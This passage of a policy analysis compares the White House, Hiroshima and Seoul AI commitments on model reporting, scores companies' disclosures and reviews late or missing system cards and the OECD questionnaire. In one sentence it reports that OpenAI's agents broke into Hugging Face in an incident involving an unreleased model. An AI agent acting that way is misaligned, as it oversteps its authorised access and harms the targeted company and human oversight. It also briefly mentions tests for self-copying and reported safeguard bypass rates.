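The G7 wrote only that its code is for organisations developing "the most advanced AI systems". The Seoul text includes models that "match" the most advanced ones, so a model that only equals the leader is in scope, which it would not be under the July text. Howell and Ifayemi found no numerical threshold in either document. Such thresholds existed elsewhere. The European Union's AI Act applies its stricter rules to general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, and President Biden's executive order set a general reporting line at 10²⁶. The number of operations is a crude proxy for what a model can do, but a company and its critics could at least agree on whether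 a model was above the threshold.

### Four models, five answers

The table shows whether each of four hypothetical models in 2026 would need a model report. All four are more capable than GPT-4 was in July 2023, and their makers have accepted all the commitments. The first is stronger than any other model on the market. The second is its maker's best so far, but weaker than rival models. The third is a smaller, cheaper variant of the first, released a month later. The fourth is as strong as the first, but only its maker's staff use it.

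| Model | White House, July 2023, fixed frontier | White House, July 2023, moving frontier | White House, September 2023 | Hiroshima | Seoul |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger than anything on the market | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Maker's best, behind rivals | Yes | No | Yes | Probably | Depends on the gap |
| Smaller variant | Yes, if the release is significant | No | No | Doubtful | Doubtful |
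| Used only inside the company | No | No | No | No | Arguable |

Only the first row is undisputed. For the second model, the answer under the White House text depends on which version the company signed and how it reads "current". Under Seoul, a model a few points behind on some tests might still "match" the leaders, but one a year behind would not.

Whether the September scope covers the smaller variant can depend on the order of release. If the company had launched it a month before the large model instead of a month after, it might well have beaten the company's previous best and so been covered, though the risk to users would have been the same.

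OpenAI's GPT-4.1 was a real case of this kind. When OpenAI released the model in April 2025 without a system card, a spokesperson told TechCrunch that it "is not a frontier model", according to the excerpt in AllSides (2025). OpenAI had said only that GPT-4.1 outperformed some of its existing models on certain tests. That would probably put the model out of scope under the moving reading of the July text, which OpenAI signed. Under the fixed reading, OpenAI owed a report if the model was stronger than the models of July 2023 and its release was significant.

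A model outside the frontier can still have problems that users would want to know about. CyberScoop reported that the testing company SplxAI found GPT-4.1 three times more likely than its predecessor to bypass security safeguards and allow intentional misuse. SplxAI sells this kind of testing, so the figure needs independent confirmation, but a system card would have let readers compare it with OpenAI's own results.

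Wang and colleagues avoided the scope problem by scoring each company on its flagship model, meaning its most prominent or capable one, though they acknowledge that other models may also be in scope. This is close to applying the September rule to every signatory, which is sensible for comparing companies but more demanding than the moving reading of the July text.

A model used only inside a company falls outside the White House and Hiroshima reporting duties because the company has not released it. The Seoul commitments cover development as well as deployment, so the company must assess the model's risks and apply its safety framework. The Seoul promise to report capabilities publicly is not tied to a release, so a critic could ask for a report on the internal model. The company could answer that the promise only restates existing best practice, which was to publish a report at launch.

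Unreleased models matter because a company can use them internally for months before anyone outside learns that they exist. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, describes internal use as a blind spot in many earlier governance proposals. She says it became a pressing issue after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in an incident involving an unreleased model.

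### What a company may keep back

Companies are sometimes justified in withholding information. If a company finds that its model can break into a common type of hospital software, publishing the working attack would put patients at risk. All three sets of commitments allow for withholding in some way, but they differ in what companies may withhold and for what reasons.

The White House commitments say that reports should include safety evaluations, including those for dangerous capabilities, "to the extent that these are responsible to publicly disclose". They do not attach this condition to limitations, societal risks or the results of adversarial testing. That is odd, because publishing a list of the prompts that defeated a model's safeguards could be as dangerous as publishing any evaluation. The condition also does not mention commercial interests. A company that left out its test results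 to keep them from competitors would have to argue that disclosing them was irresponsible, which would be a weak argument.

The September version kept this clause unchanged. It added a requirement that red-teaming and sharing information with other companies and governments should be consistent with privacy laws, regulations and contracts. A company could cite a confidentiality agreement with an outside tester as a reason for not passing on what the tester found. The commitment to publish reports has no such exception.

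The Hiroshima clause is the last sentence of action 4: "Such reporting should safeguard intellectual property rights." It follows passages on sharing information with the public and with authorities, and seems to apply to both. Intellectual property is narrower than commercial sensitivity. Elsewhere the code mentions "intellectual property and trade secrets", which suggests that the drafters saw a difference between the two. The G7 wrote no explicit exception for dangerous information, although action 4 refers to sharing it "responsibly". Action 3, on model reports, has no withholding clause, and hardly needs one because it only gives examples of what a report should include.

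The most developed clause is paragraph VII of the Seoul commitments, which lets signatories withhold information about how they carry out their commitments if publishing it would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information "to a degree disproportionate to the societal benefit". The exception applies only "insofar as" publication would do harm, so the company should still publish the rest. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* reported the clause more broadly, as meaning that companies need not provide any information in such cases.

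In the hospital example, a Seoul signatory should therefore report publicly that it tested for cyberattacks and how close the model came to its threshold, and give its home government the details of the attack. A White House signatory could publish a similar summary without the details, which commitment 6 would not require it to give to anyone. Under the Hiroshima code, the company should share the details with relevant authorities, as appropriate.

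Under all three texts, the company decides what to withhold. It judges what is responsible to disclose, what would infringe its intellectual property, and whether a commercial loss outweighs a benefit to society. Leaving that last judgement to the company is awkward, because the company bears the whole loss and receives little of the benefit. The Seoul text improves on a plain exemption for trade secrets by making companies consider the benefit to society, but it doesn't assign anyone to review their decisions.

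Companies also do not have to say when they have withheld something, so readers cannot tell whether a result was withheld or the test was never run.

### What could go public before training

*What information should be shared with whom "before and during training"?* (Belfield, 2025) is the most detailed attempt to apply the Seoul clause. Belfield, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, combines paragraph I, on assessing risks before and during training, with the transparency promise in paragraph VII. He lists eight kinds of information that a company could share before it starts to train a frontier model, and considers whether each could go to the public or only to trusted actors.

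| Information | What it would help outsiders do | Reason for caution |
|---|---|---|
| Expected start and end dates of training | Prepare for the model, for example by scheduling tests | Rivals could change their own release plans |
| Expected computing power | See whether the model will cross a legal threshold | Gives rivals clues to cost and performance |
| Description of the training data | Judge particular dangers, such as a model trained on biological sequences | Good data is a competitive advantage |
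| Expected capabilities, and whether they approach a threshold | Prepare for new risks | Gives rivals clues to performance |
| Plan for monitoring the model during training | Judge whether the company would notice a surprise | Could reveal weaknesses in its security |
| Location, owner, size and energy source of the computers | Confirm that nobody is training a model in secret, and estimate emissions | Could help attackers, and reveals costs |
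| Security measures | Judge whether thieves or saboteurs could get in | Details would help attackers |
| Who will test the model, with what support and for how long | Judge how rigorous the tests will be | Little, since companies publish this later anyway |

Belfield writes that governments used to learn of a powerful new model from the company's blog post, and that testers, police forces and schools could prepare better with early notice. He expects the burden on companies to be small because nobody starts an expensive training run without knowing where and when it will take place.

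The proposal would also make some claims easier to check. The length of a training run, the computing power and the amount of data are all related to how capable the finished model should be, so outsiders could question a company that announced a huge training run but predicted only modest abilities. The company would still supply most of the figures and could falsify them consistently, but a few facts are visible from outside. Belfield mentions that satellite data can show gas turbines on a site or its connection to a nearby power plant.

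Belfield's clearest proposal is about security. A company could tell the public whether its protection is good enough to meet its commitments, and tell its home government exactly what that protection consists of. For five of the other kinds of information, including computing power and training data, he concludes only that companies must weigh the costs against the benefits. This is faithful to the Seoul clause, but like the clause, it leaves open the hardest question, which is how to do the weighing. For example, companies often call their training data commercially sensitive, and Belfield notes the allegation that disclosure could also provide evidence for copyright lawsuits. It isn't obvious that avoiding a lawsuit should count as a commercial interest to be weighed against the public benefit.

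### Sharing with a home government in 2026

The United States is the home government of eleven of the twenty Seoul signatories. In August 2026 the White House agreed with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other companies on a new voluntary framework that lets developers give the government a frontier model to review for up to 30 days before release. Nolan reports that officials told companies to submit models as close as possible to their final form, and that several officials from across the administration would run the review.

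This is much later in a model's life than Belfield had in mind, but earlier than when Google shared Gemini 2.5 Pro with the British institute. It could also limit internal use, since a company's employees would reportedly have restricted access to the model during the review.

The government does not plan to publish the framework. According to Nolan's sources, it covers closed models, which outsiders cannot download, if they are state-of-the-art and pose a risk to national security, but officials have not clearly defined either condition. Under an order that President Trump signed in June, the director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, and the tests used to decide may be classified. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a non-profit that campaigns for stricter AI rules, objected that a rulebook meant to protect the public does not work if only technology companies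 know what is in it.

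## Did companies publish a report with each new model?

By the end of 2024, every White House signatory had published something about what its main AI model or product could do, but only five had published safety evaluations aimed at severe risks. In 2025 Google, OpenAI and xAI each released a prominent model without a report. Google and xAI published reports weeks later, and OpenAI decided that its model did not need one.

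### The first year

In July 2024, a year after the first White House announcement, Melissa Heikkilä of MIT Technology Review asked the seven original signatories what they had done about each commitment. All but Inflection replied. According to Wang and colleagues' summary of her article, she found that companies had taken technical steps such as red-teaming and watermarking, and had funded safety research. She found less evidence of progress on public reporting, information sharing, and rewards for outsiders who find flaws. Her main evidence was the companies' own brief replies, though outside researchers also commented on them.

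Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* came out around the same time and was harsher. Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher who tracked the companies' safety work, told Transformer that most of them technically met most commitments, but often weakly. Microsoft and Meta, for instance, did not appear to test whether their models could copy themselves, an area named in commitment 1. Meta replied that it tested for autonomous hacking ability, which could be a precursor to self-copying.

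Grant Fergusson of EPIC, a digital policy group, complained that even when a company claimed to have red-teamed a model thoroughly, outsiders didn't know the results or exactly what the testers had looked for.

Some reports were also late. OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024 but didn't publish its system card until August, so people used the model for almost three months without one. Transformer cited a Washington Post article reporting that OpenAI had rushed through its internal testing of GPT-4o in a single week. With a system card at release, readers could have judged whether a week was enough.

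### How the researchers scored the companies

Wang and colleagues collected each signatory's press releases, technical reports, model cards and policies instead of asking the companies for information. They then used an AI search service to look for anything they had missed, asking it the same question for every company and indicator. They ignored leaks, press coverage and outside analysis so that each company's score depended only on what it chose to publish.

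The two researchers who did the scoring justified their answers with a source and a quotation, and they agreed on 75.6% of the answers. All four researchers discussed the rest until they settled on a score.

Wang and colleagues are a little generous in calling this substantial agreement. About half of the final answers were yes, and two people guessing at that rate would agree about half the time, so the scorers were roughly midway between chance and perfect agreement. The final scores are probably more reliable than that, because the researchers wrote more specific criteria as they worked through their disagreements.

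The researchers scored o1 as OpenAI's flagship model and the later version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet as Anthropic's. For signatories that generally do not build models, they scored a product instead, such as Donovan, which Scale AI sells for military and intelligence planning. For Google, they scored Gemini 1.0, although Google had released Gemini 1.5 during 2024. Google's score may therefore describe its reporting at the end of 2023 better than its reporting a year later.

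A "no" under most of the commitments is hard to interpret, because a company can keep them without publishing any evidence. The seven indicators drawn from commitment 6 mostly avoid this problem, because that commitment was itself a promise to publish. The researchers may still have missed some documents, since companies sometimes bury them deep in their websites or take them down.

### Seven questions about reporting

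The average score across all 30 indicators was 53.3% (54% in the published paper's abstract). OpenAI came first with 83.3% and Apple last with 13.3%. Public reporting averaged 64%. Of the eight commitments, only watermarking scored higher, partly because companies that make no images or audio received those points automatically.

The average for public reporting combines parts that scored very differently. The counts below come from the individual company scores in Wang and colleagues' appendices.

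| Indicator | What earned a yes | Companies, out of 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | Public documentation of what the model or system can do | 16 |
| Inappropriate uses | Unintended or prohibited uses | 15 |
| Limitations | Limitations of this model, not of AI in general | 12 |
| Appropriate uses | Intended uses | 12 |
| Societal risks | A description of the model's effects on risks such as bias | 7 |
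| Safety evaluations | Evaluations aimed at severe risks, such as weapons or child safety | 5 |
| Adversarial testing | Results of tests of whether the model was fit to release | 5 |

Companies earned 86% of the possible points on the first four indicators and 35% on the last three. To meet the first four, a company mostly has to describe its product, which it would do anyway. Wang and colleagues attribute the perfect score on capabilities to market forces, since a company that wants customers will tell them what its model can do. A list of prohibited uses also protects the company if a customer misuses the product. Publishing test results helps the company less and may embarrass it.

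Half of the signatories had published neither safety evaluations for severe risks nor adversarial testing results. They were Adobe, Apple, Cohere, Inflection, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI. Of these, only Inflection had signed in July 2023.

| Reporting indicators met, out of 7 | Companies |
|---|---|
| 7 | Anthropic |
| 6 | Amazon, Google, IBM, Nvidia |
| 5 | Cohere, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI |
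| 4 | Salesforce, Stability AI |
| 3 | Adobe, Inflection, Palantir, Scale AI |
| 1 | Apple |

OpenAI's position is surprising because it had the highest overall score. Only OpenAI and Anthropic passed all three of the indicators that most companies failed, and OpenAI lost its points on two of the easier ones. The researchers decided that the o1 system card discussed several safety challenges but did not describe the model's limitations comprehensively. They also found that OpenAI's usage policies covered prohibited uses of its models but not appropriate ones.

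The July 2023 signatories met 76% of the reporting indicators, compared with 61% for the September 2023 signatories. The gap was wider across all eight commitments, at 69.0% compared with 44.6%. Wang and colleagues suggest that the first group's business already fitted the commitments better. This is plausible because the White House began with the companies building the most powerful models, and some of those companies already published model reports.

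Some signatories may not belong in the comparison. The researchers automatically gave Palantir the points for protecting model files because it does not develop frontier models, but they still marked it down for publishing no safety evaluations. Excusing it from both would have been more consistent. However, leaving out Palantir and Scale AI raises the reporting average only from 64% to 67%.

### What a yes or a no leaves out

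Each answer earned one point or none, so companies that disclosed very different amounts could get the same score. Nvidia published results from safety tests of its Nemotron model but included none on chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, so it received a "no" for safety evaluations. Salesforce also received a "no" because the researchers found nothing at all. Amazon reported using staff, outsiders and automated tools to red-team its Nova models but did not publish the results, so it got no credit for adversarial testing. Adobe also got none because the researchers found no relevant evidence.

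Differences among the companies that passed are harder to see. A press release about Adobe's image generator was enough to pass on capabilities, as was OpenAI's much more detailed account of o1. Neither had to be complete, or understandable to the users the White House wanted to inform.

The standard also seems to have differed between companies. Adobe met the criterion on limitations because it keeps a list of known problems with its image generator. OpenAI failed because its description was not comprehensive, although the written criterion asks only for limitations specific to the model. The researchers may have had good reasons, since a reader expects more from the maker of a general-purpose model than from the maker of an image tool. But OpenAI would have moved up to joint second place on reporting if the researchers had accepted the limitations it described.

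Wang and colleagues acknowledge that yes-or-no scores may be reductive. They chose them because narrow questions leave less room for personal judgement, and they released their reasons and sources so that others could score the same evidence differently. This is a reasonable choice for a first study of sixteen companies. The White House never defined a good report, so rating quality on a five-point scale would have required the researchers to write their own definition.

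The bigger problem is that none of the seven questions covers whether the company published a report with each significant release, which commitment 6 promises. The researchers accepted suitable information from any of the company's documents. Anthropic received its points for limitations and uses based on the March 2024 model card for Claude 3, although the model being assessed was a later version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Reusing a list of appropriate uses is reasonable if the uses have not changed, but reusing a list of limitations is riskier because a new model may have lost some old weaknesses and acquired others.

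The scores also don't show when a report was published. A company that published its report on launch day would receive the same points as one that published three months later, as long as both reports were out by the end of 2024.

### Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available to everyone on 25 March 2025. In *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report*, published in Fortune on 9 April, Nolan and Kahn (2025) wrote that the release appeared to violate promises Google had made to the US government and at international summits. Google explained that the release was experimental but, according to Nolan and Kahn, did not answer their questions about government testing of the model.

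Google published a six-page model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro in mid-April, about three weeks after the model's release. Fortune reported that Google called any suggestion that it had reneged on its commitments "inaccurate". The company said it would publish a more detailed technical report when it made a final version of the Gemini 2.5 Pro models fully available. It published a longer version of the card, with results of specific safety tests, at the end of April.

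Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington think tank, called the first version "meager" and took it as a sign that companies were cutting back on safety and transparency as they rushed models to market. On 18 April, Gülen reported in *Experts say Gemini 2.5 safety report is too thin* (2025) that experts still found it hard to assess the model's risks because key details were missing. He added that Google, unlike its rivals, published technical reports only for models it considered past the experimental stage.

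Google's policy has some merit, because a company that is still changing a model may have to rewrite its report several times, and early users can help it find weaknesses worth reporting. But this argument suits a trial with a few hundred testers better than a free release to the public. Google also weakened the argument by publishing a preliminary card in April, before the final version was ready, and it is hard to see why it could not have done so in March.

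Google also decides when a model stops being "experimental", so under this policy it decides when the report is due, however many people are already using the model.

### GPT-4.1 and Grok 4

OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without its own system card, saying that the model was not at the frontier. Two days later it released the more capable o3 and o4-mini with a system card. OpenAI was evidently still publishing model reports, but only for the models it considered most important.

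The case for exempting less capable models from reporting is strongest for dangerous capabilities. If a company has tested its most capable model for help with biological weapons and found the risk acceptable, a weaker model is less likely to pose an unacceptable risk. But the weaker model may have worse safeguards or different limitations. OpenAI offered GPT-4.1 to developers who would build products on it, and they needed to know where it failed and which uses to avoid. A short report that covered these points and referred to the tests of stronger models for the rest would have met most of that need with little work.

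xAI released Grok 4 on 9 July 2025 and promoted it as the most intelligent model in the world, so it could hardly have argued that the model fell short of the frontier. It published no system card with the release. Researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic criticised the omission publicly. They work for xAI's competitors, but anyone could check that the report was missing. Dan Hendrycks, the company's safety adviser, replied that xAI had tested Grok 4 for dangerous capabilities, though the company had not published the results. A model card followed on 20 August, six weeks after the launch.

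Grok 4 is the clearest of the three cases of users lacking a report when they needed one. Whether xAI broke a promise is less clear, because it signed only the Seoul text, with its condensed reporting promise, and the test scores in its launch announcement arguably covered capabilities.

| Model | Release | Model report | Company's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 25 March 2025 | Six pages after about three weeks, longer version at the end of April | The release was experimental |
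| GPT-4.1 (OpenAI) | April 2025 | No system card | Not a frontier model |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | 9 July 2025 | After six weeks | Its adviser said that it had tested for dangerous capabilities |

### The complaint to Google

The British lawmakers wrote to Google on 29 August 2025 as part of a campaign by PauseAI, whose members had emailed their representatives to ask for support. The first 60 signatories included former defence secretary Des Browne and digital rights campaigner Beeban Kidron. PauseAI's *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025) now lists 63 parliamentarians from more than ten parties, along with four civil society organisations. Hassabis leads Google DeepMind, which develops Gemini.

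Fortune wrote that the lawmakers accused Google of releasing the model without key safety information. MLex's *Google DeepMind accused of breaking AI safety commitments by UK lawmakers* (2025) summarised the accusation as a release "without a safety evaluation", which could suggest that Google had not tested the model at all. The evidence supports the narrower charge that Google had not published an evaluation.

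A Google spokesperson told TIME that the company's models undergo rigorous safety checks, including by the UK AI Security Institute and other outside testers, and that Gemini 2.5 was no exception. This reply addresses whether Google tested the model, but not why the public had to wait for the results. Google itself said that it gave the institute access only after the release.

By August the report had been public for months, so the lawmakers were concerned with the precedent set by its late release. Browne warned that if leading companies treated the commitments as optional, others might race to deploy powerful models without proper safeguards. The lawmakers wanted Google to give a timeline for future reports and to clarify its commitments on deployment and on working with government testers. Kidron added that people need to know who has tested a model and when.

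PauseAI is a campaign group, but its *Open Letter Background Information* relies on facts that others can check, such as the date the model became free to use and Google's statement to TechCrunch. Fortune's reporters had reached a similar conclusion in April, more than four months before the letter. The lawmakers would have had a stronger case under the White House text, but they had a closer interest in a promise that their own government had brokered.

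### Counting releases instead of companies

Wang and colleagues published their search scripts, sources and reasoning, so other researchers could repeat the assessment for models from 2025 and 2026. To find out whether companies report on each new model, those researchers would need to score every significant release rather than one flagship per company. Under the 2024 method, a company that released ten models in a year and wrote an excellent report on only the flagship could receive full marks.

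They would also need to record the number of days between each release and its report. If a company offers a model to a few business customers in May and to the public in July, the count could start in either month. May seems the better choice because the first customers also need to know the model's limitations, though a company could fairly reply that the White House text covers only public releases. When a company publishes a short card and expands it later, as Google did in April 2025, researchers could record two dates, one for the first document of any kind and one for the first that includes safety test results.

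## What did the Hiroshima questionnaire collect?

Wang and colleagues had to search company websites for evidence to score the White House signatories. For the Hiroshima code, the G7 instead invited organisations to describe their own practices on a common form, and the OECD publishes the answers. By late 2025, 24 organisations had completed the form. They described their risk management at some length, but the answers are hard to compare, and the largest developers often referred readers to documents they had already published.

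### From a code to a form

The code did not name any organisations that had accepted it, so the G7 had no list of companies to monitor. In March 2024 its ministers met in Trento under Italy's presidency and promised tools for monitoring how organisations applied the code. *Hiroshima AI Process*, a chronology by the advocacy group Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), quotes the promise, which covered organisations that "will commit to these outcomes on a voluntary basis". The G7 asked the OECD to develop the tools, and G7 leaders backed the plan at their Apulia summit that June. Companies could join by answering questions, without signing anything.

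A task force of 17 organisations helped the OECD draft the questions, according to the OECD's *The G7 Hiroshima AI Process*. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI took part, as did research institutes and the non-profit SaferAI. Several companies therefore helped write questions they would later answer. Their knowledge of what records a developer keeps was useful, but they also had an interest in avoiding awkward questions.

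The OECD then tested the draft with 20 organisations from ten countries, including start-ups, global technology companies, research institutions and firms that audit AI systems. The G7 ministers dated this pilot from 19 July to 6 September 2024, although the G7's *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima artificial intelligence process* (2024) gives 9 July as the start. Digital Policy Alert's *Issued report on the pilot phase of the application of Hiroshima Process* reports that participants approved of the code's coverage of the main risks but found some questions repetitive, wanted clearer instructions and definitions, and worried about what would happen to confidential information. The G7 planned to shorten the text, build an online form and design a brand for participants. After the first full round, companies still complained about overlapping questions and vague terms.

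The OECD opened the questionnaire on 7 February 2025 and set 15 April as the first deadline. Digital Policy Alert's *OECD launched framework to monitor application of the G7 Hiroshima AI Code* lists 13 companies that had committed to take part, seven Japanese and six American. Since the deadline, organisations have been able to submit answers at any time, and the OECD invites them to update their answers every year.

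Under the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, an organisation must answer every question, attest that its answers are accurate to the best of its knowledge, and complete the form again at least every 12 months. OECD staff check only that the organisation comes from an eligible country, has answered every question and has provided working links.

The OECD may remove an organisation from its list for giving inaccurate information or acting inconsistently with its answers. Removal could embarrass a company that uses its listing to win customers. But the rules do not make anyone responsible for looking for such cases, so the OECD would probably depend on journalists, customers or former employees to report them.

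### Thirty-nine questions about the organisation

*The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), written for Brookings and the Center for Democracy and Technology, is the main outside assessment of the first round. The researchers read all 24 submissions, surveyed 110 people who work on AI and interviewed some of those involved. They counted 39 questions in the questionnaire, in seven sections of two to eight questions each.

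They also sum up each section in a question of their own. The security question is "What steps do organizations take to address security vulnerabilities, privacy incidents, and related risks?" and the content authentication question is "How do organizations inform users that they are interacting with AI-generated content?" An organisation can answer both without naming any of its models.

The third section comes closest to action 3 of the code, under which organisations should publish a report for each significant new release. In Bogen and colleagues' summary, the OECD asks whether organisations "publish clear reports or documentation" on their systems' capabilities and limitations. A company's answer does not replace the reports themselves.

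A developer could state on the form in April that it publishes a system card with every major model, then release a new model without one in May. The April answer would have been accurate when written, and the company may not have to revise it for almost a year, even though Action 3 would call for a report on the May model. This gap mattered in the first round. Google's answers appeared in April 2025, the same month it published its first, late report on Gemini 2.5 Pro. Readers would not be able to tell from a description of Google's usual practice whether that report came out on time.

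The form can still provide information that a model report normally leaves out, such as whether a company has a team that handles incidents and whether anyone on its board is responsible for AI risk. A hospital choosing between two suppliers might want to know both. These facts do not change with every release, so collecting them once a year makes sense.

The OECD did not require answers to cover the whole organisation. Of the 24 respondents, 13 described company-wide practices, 10 mixed these with information on particular models, and one wrote mainly about specific models. Some wrote as developers and others as deployers. The respondents told the OECD they had been unsure which approach it wanted.

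### Who answered

The OECD published the first 19 sets of answers in April 2025, including those from 12 of the 13 companies that had committed in February. The thirteenth, Amazon, filed later in the year, as did ABEJA and Hitachi from Japan, Milestone from Denmark and TELUS Digital from Canada. That brought the total to 24 organisations by late November.

Published totals differ. *How are AI developers managing risks?* (Perset and Fialho Esposito, 2025), the OECD's own analysis, covered the 20 organisations that had answered by the time of the analysis. The OECD now gives a first-round total of 25 and says the paper analysed all of them, although the paper's abstract refers to 20. CAIDP also counted 25 organisations in May 2026.

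Nine of the 24 respondents were Japanese and seven were American. The large Japanese share is unsurprising, since Japan started the Hiroshima process and its government kept promoting it. It is more striking that no organisation from France, Italy or the United Kingdom had answered by November 2025, although Italy held the G7 presidency when the group commissioned the questionnaire. Eighteen respondents had at least 250 employees, and three had fewer than ten.

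Only six of the 26 companies that had signed the White House or Seoul commitments answered the questionnaire: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Salesforce. Among the leading developers, Meta, Mistral AI and xAI did not answer, although Meta and Mistral AI had helped to prepare the questionnaire. Bogen and colleagues note that fewer than half of the 17 task force members filed answers, and suggest that companies need better reasons to take part, such as credit when they bid for contracts.

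Two other signatories, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute, were not eligible because they are Emirati. The OECD accepts organisations from its member countries, from members of the Global Partnership on AI and from places that adhere to the OECD's recommendation on AI. Bogen and colleagues list the United Arab Emirates among 13 countries whose governments support the Hiroshima process but whose organisations cannot take part.

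The table shows how long each leading developer's first answers were and whether the company was listed among those that had pledged by May 2026 to use a revised questionnaire. Salesforce is included because it signed the White House commitments.

| Company | First-round answers | Pages | Pledged to use version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Yes | 23 | Yes |
| Anthropic | Yes | 10 | No |
| Google | Yes | 28 | No |
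| Microsoft | Yes | 60 | Yes |
| OpenAI | Yes | 30 | Yes |
| Salesforce | Yes | 34 | Yes |
| Cohere | No | – | Yes |
| Mistral AI | No | – | Yes |
| Meta | No | – | No |
| xAI | No | – | No |

Response length is a poor measure of quality, but its range shows how differently participants understood the same 39 questions. According to the appendix by Bogen and colleagues, Anthropic's response was four pages shorter than that of Korea's Fayston Preparatory School and 50 pages shorter than Microsoft's. The OECD set no minimum or maximum length, and some participants later suggested a limit because the longest answers were hard to read.

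### What the OECD found in the answers

The OECD set out its findings section by section, based on 19 sets of answers in *Shaping trustworthy AI* and later 20 in *G7 AI transparency reporting*. The table below combines the findings from both.

| Section of the questionnaire | Main findings |
|---|---|
| Identifying and evaluating risk | Methods varied. Larger firms looked more at risks to society as a whole, smaller ones at risks in their own sector |
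| Managing risk and information security | All the organisations reported several layers of safeguards, such as filtering data, testing in isolated environments and monitoring |
| Reporting on AI systems | Companies that serve consumers often published model reports. Suppliers to other businesses mostly informed their clients privately |
| Governance and incidents | Most organisations handled AI risk within their existing management structures or had set up special ones. Several published updates on incidents |
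| Marking AI-generated content | Many told users when they were dealing with AI. A few large firms led in the use of technical tools such as watermarks |
| Research on safety | Organisations reported increasing investment, often with universities or public bodies |
| Benefits to society | Examples included tools for diagnosing tuberculosis and teaching digital skills |

Some of these findings carry little information. An organisation that volunteers for a public questionnaire is unlikely to admit that it has only one safeguard. The OECD's conclusion that investment in safety research is growing rests on the organisations' own statements, since there was no earlier round to compare with. The 20 organisations also chose to take part, so their practices may be better than those of developers that did not.

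The findings are more useful where the answers differed. A supplier that explains a model's weaknesses only in its contracts may keep its clients well informed, but patients or job applicants affected by a client's use of the model will not see the information. The OECD also found that companies were inconsistent about disclosing their training data, and that contact with civil society was less developed than with universities and governments.

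When the OECD opened the questionnaire, it promised that the results would make it easier to compare how organisations reduce risk. In its post on the 20 submissions, it acknowledged that "comparability across reports is sometimes limited". It attributed this to a broad definition of advanced AI, which had let very different organisations take part. Small teams adapting existing models for a regional language answered the same questions as the companies building the most powerful models. The participants suggested more structured answer options and separate sets of questions for developers, deployers and research bodies.

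### Why the answers stayed general

Bogen and colleagues are blunter than the OECD. They describe most answers, even the relatively detailed ones, as high-level and hard to verify. Organisations wrote about their red-teaming but rarely gave figures such as error rates or test scores. Many did not clearly distinguish practices they had adopted from those they were planning or trying out. If a company said it "uses" a safeguard, a reader might not be able to tell whether it covered every product or a single trial.

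The answers lacked detail partly because many questions took the form "Does your organization do X?", which a company can answer truthfully with a few general sentences. On privacy, for example, organisations tended to write that they had policies but said little about how they keep personal details out of training data. Answers about who is accountable for risk were similarly general.

About a third of the organisations relied heavily on links to other documents, and some gave links instead of an answer. Bogen and colleagues found this pattern more often among large firms that already published a lot. They observe that the companies under the most public scrutiny may give less detail, even though they are best able to provide it. Smaller organisations with few existing documents tended to answer on the form itself.

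Links save work and may lead to better material than a short answer could contain. For example, a reader will learn more from an OpenAI system card than from a paragraph summarising it. But if 24 organisations each link to a different kind of document, the form no longer gives their answers a common structure. Linked pages may also change or disappear, so a reader in 2027 could not be sure what a company was referring to in 2025.

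The Japanese telecommunications company KDDI used a generative AI model to draft its answers from public sources within seconds, and its staff then checked the drafts. KDDI's Koichi Takagi describes the method in *Transparency Report for AI Governance Handbook* (Ema, Kudo and Jitsuzumi, 2025), a guide for organisations that want to take part. He recommends the method partly because it avoids the risk of revealing confidential information.

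The method is efficient, and a summary of scattered documents has some value, but anyone with the same questions and a similar AI model could have produced much the same draft. If other companies worked this way, the OECD mainly collected information that was already public. In interviews, some companies said they had mostly reorganised public material, while others said they had needed to gather new information internally. The questionnaire probably added more to public knowledge about the second group.

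The assessment by Bogen and colleagues has limits. Google, Microsoft and Amazon give money to Brookings, and one of the researchers had moved to Amazon's cloud business by the time the assessment appeared. These ties do not seem to have softened the researchers' criticism of the largest developers. The researchers recruited survey respondents through LinkedIn, mailing lists and similar channels, so the respondents may not be typical of people who work on AI. About half were familiar with the questionnaire, but not in detail.

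CAIDP had a more basic objection. In June 2025 it welcomed the first answers as a meaningful step towards accountability, but told G7 leaders that voluntary commitments would not provide the legal clarity needed to protect human rights, and that it wanted the principles turned into enforceable rules. Better questions would do little to address this, because a company could still decline to answer.

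Business at OECD, which represents companies' views to the OECD, supported the discretion that CAIDP criticised. In its *Statement on the G7 Hiroshima AI Process Reporting Framework* (2025), it backed a common format that companies would use "at the discretion of individual organizations", and thought this could make companies easier to compare. The first round suggests that a common list of questions is not enough to make companies comparable if each organisation decides for itself what the questions cover.

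### The dispute over ranking

On 3 June 2025, Arisa Ema of the University of Tokyo and two colleagues, Fumiko Kudo and Toshiya Jitsuzumi, held a meeting on the questionnaire. They had interviewed 11 of the first 19 participants, seven Japanese companies and four American ones. Most of the interviewees came, as did Japanese officials and academics. The researchers presented criteria for judging the answers and a sample ranking. *Preliminary Insights and Recommendations for HAIP Reporting Framework* (Ema, Kudo and Jitsuzumi, 2025) reports that some participants "expressed strong concerns and objections".

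The OECD's post on the findings reports the same opposition from participants, who said a ranking could penalise honesty and discourage organisations from taking part.

The handbook advises organisations to answer every question, writing "not yet implemented" where that is the case. Suppose two companies both lack a way for outsiders to report dangerous flaws in their models. One admits this and gives a date for setting one up, while the other writes warmly about its commitment to openness. A careless scorer could easily give the second company more points. Companies would soon notice and admit less in the next round.

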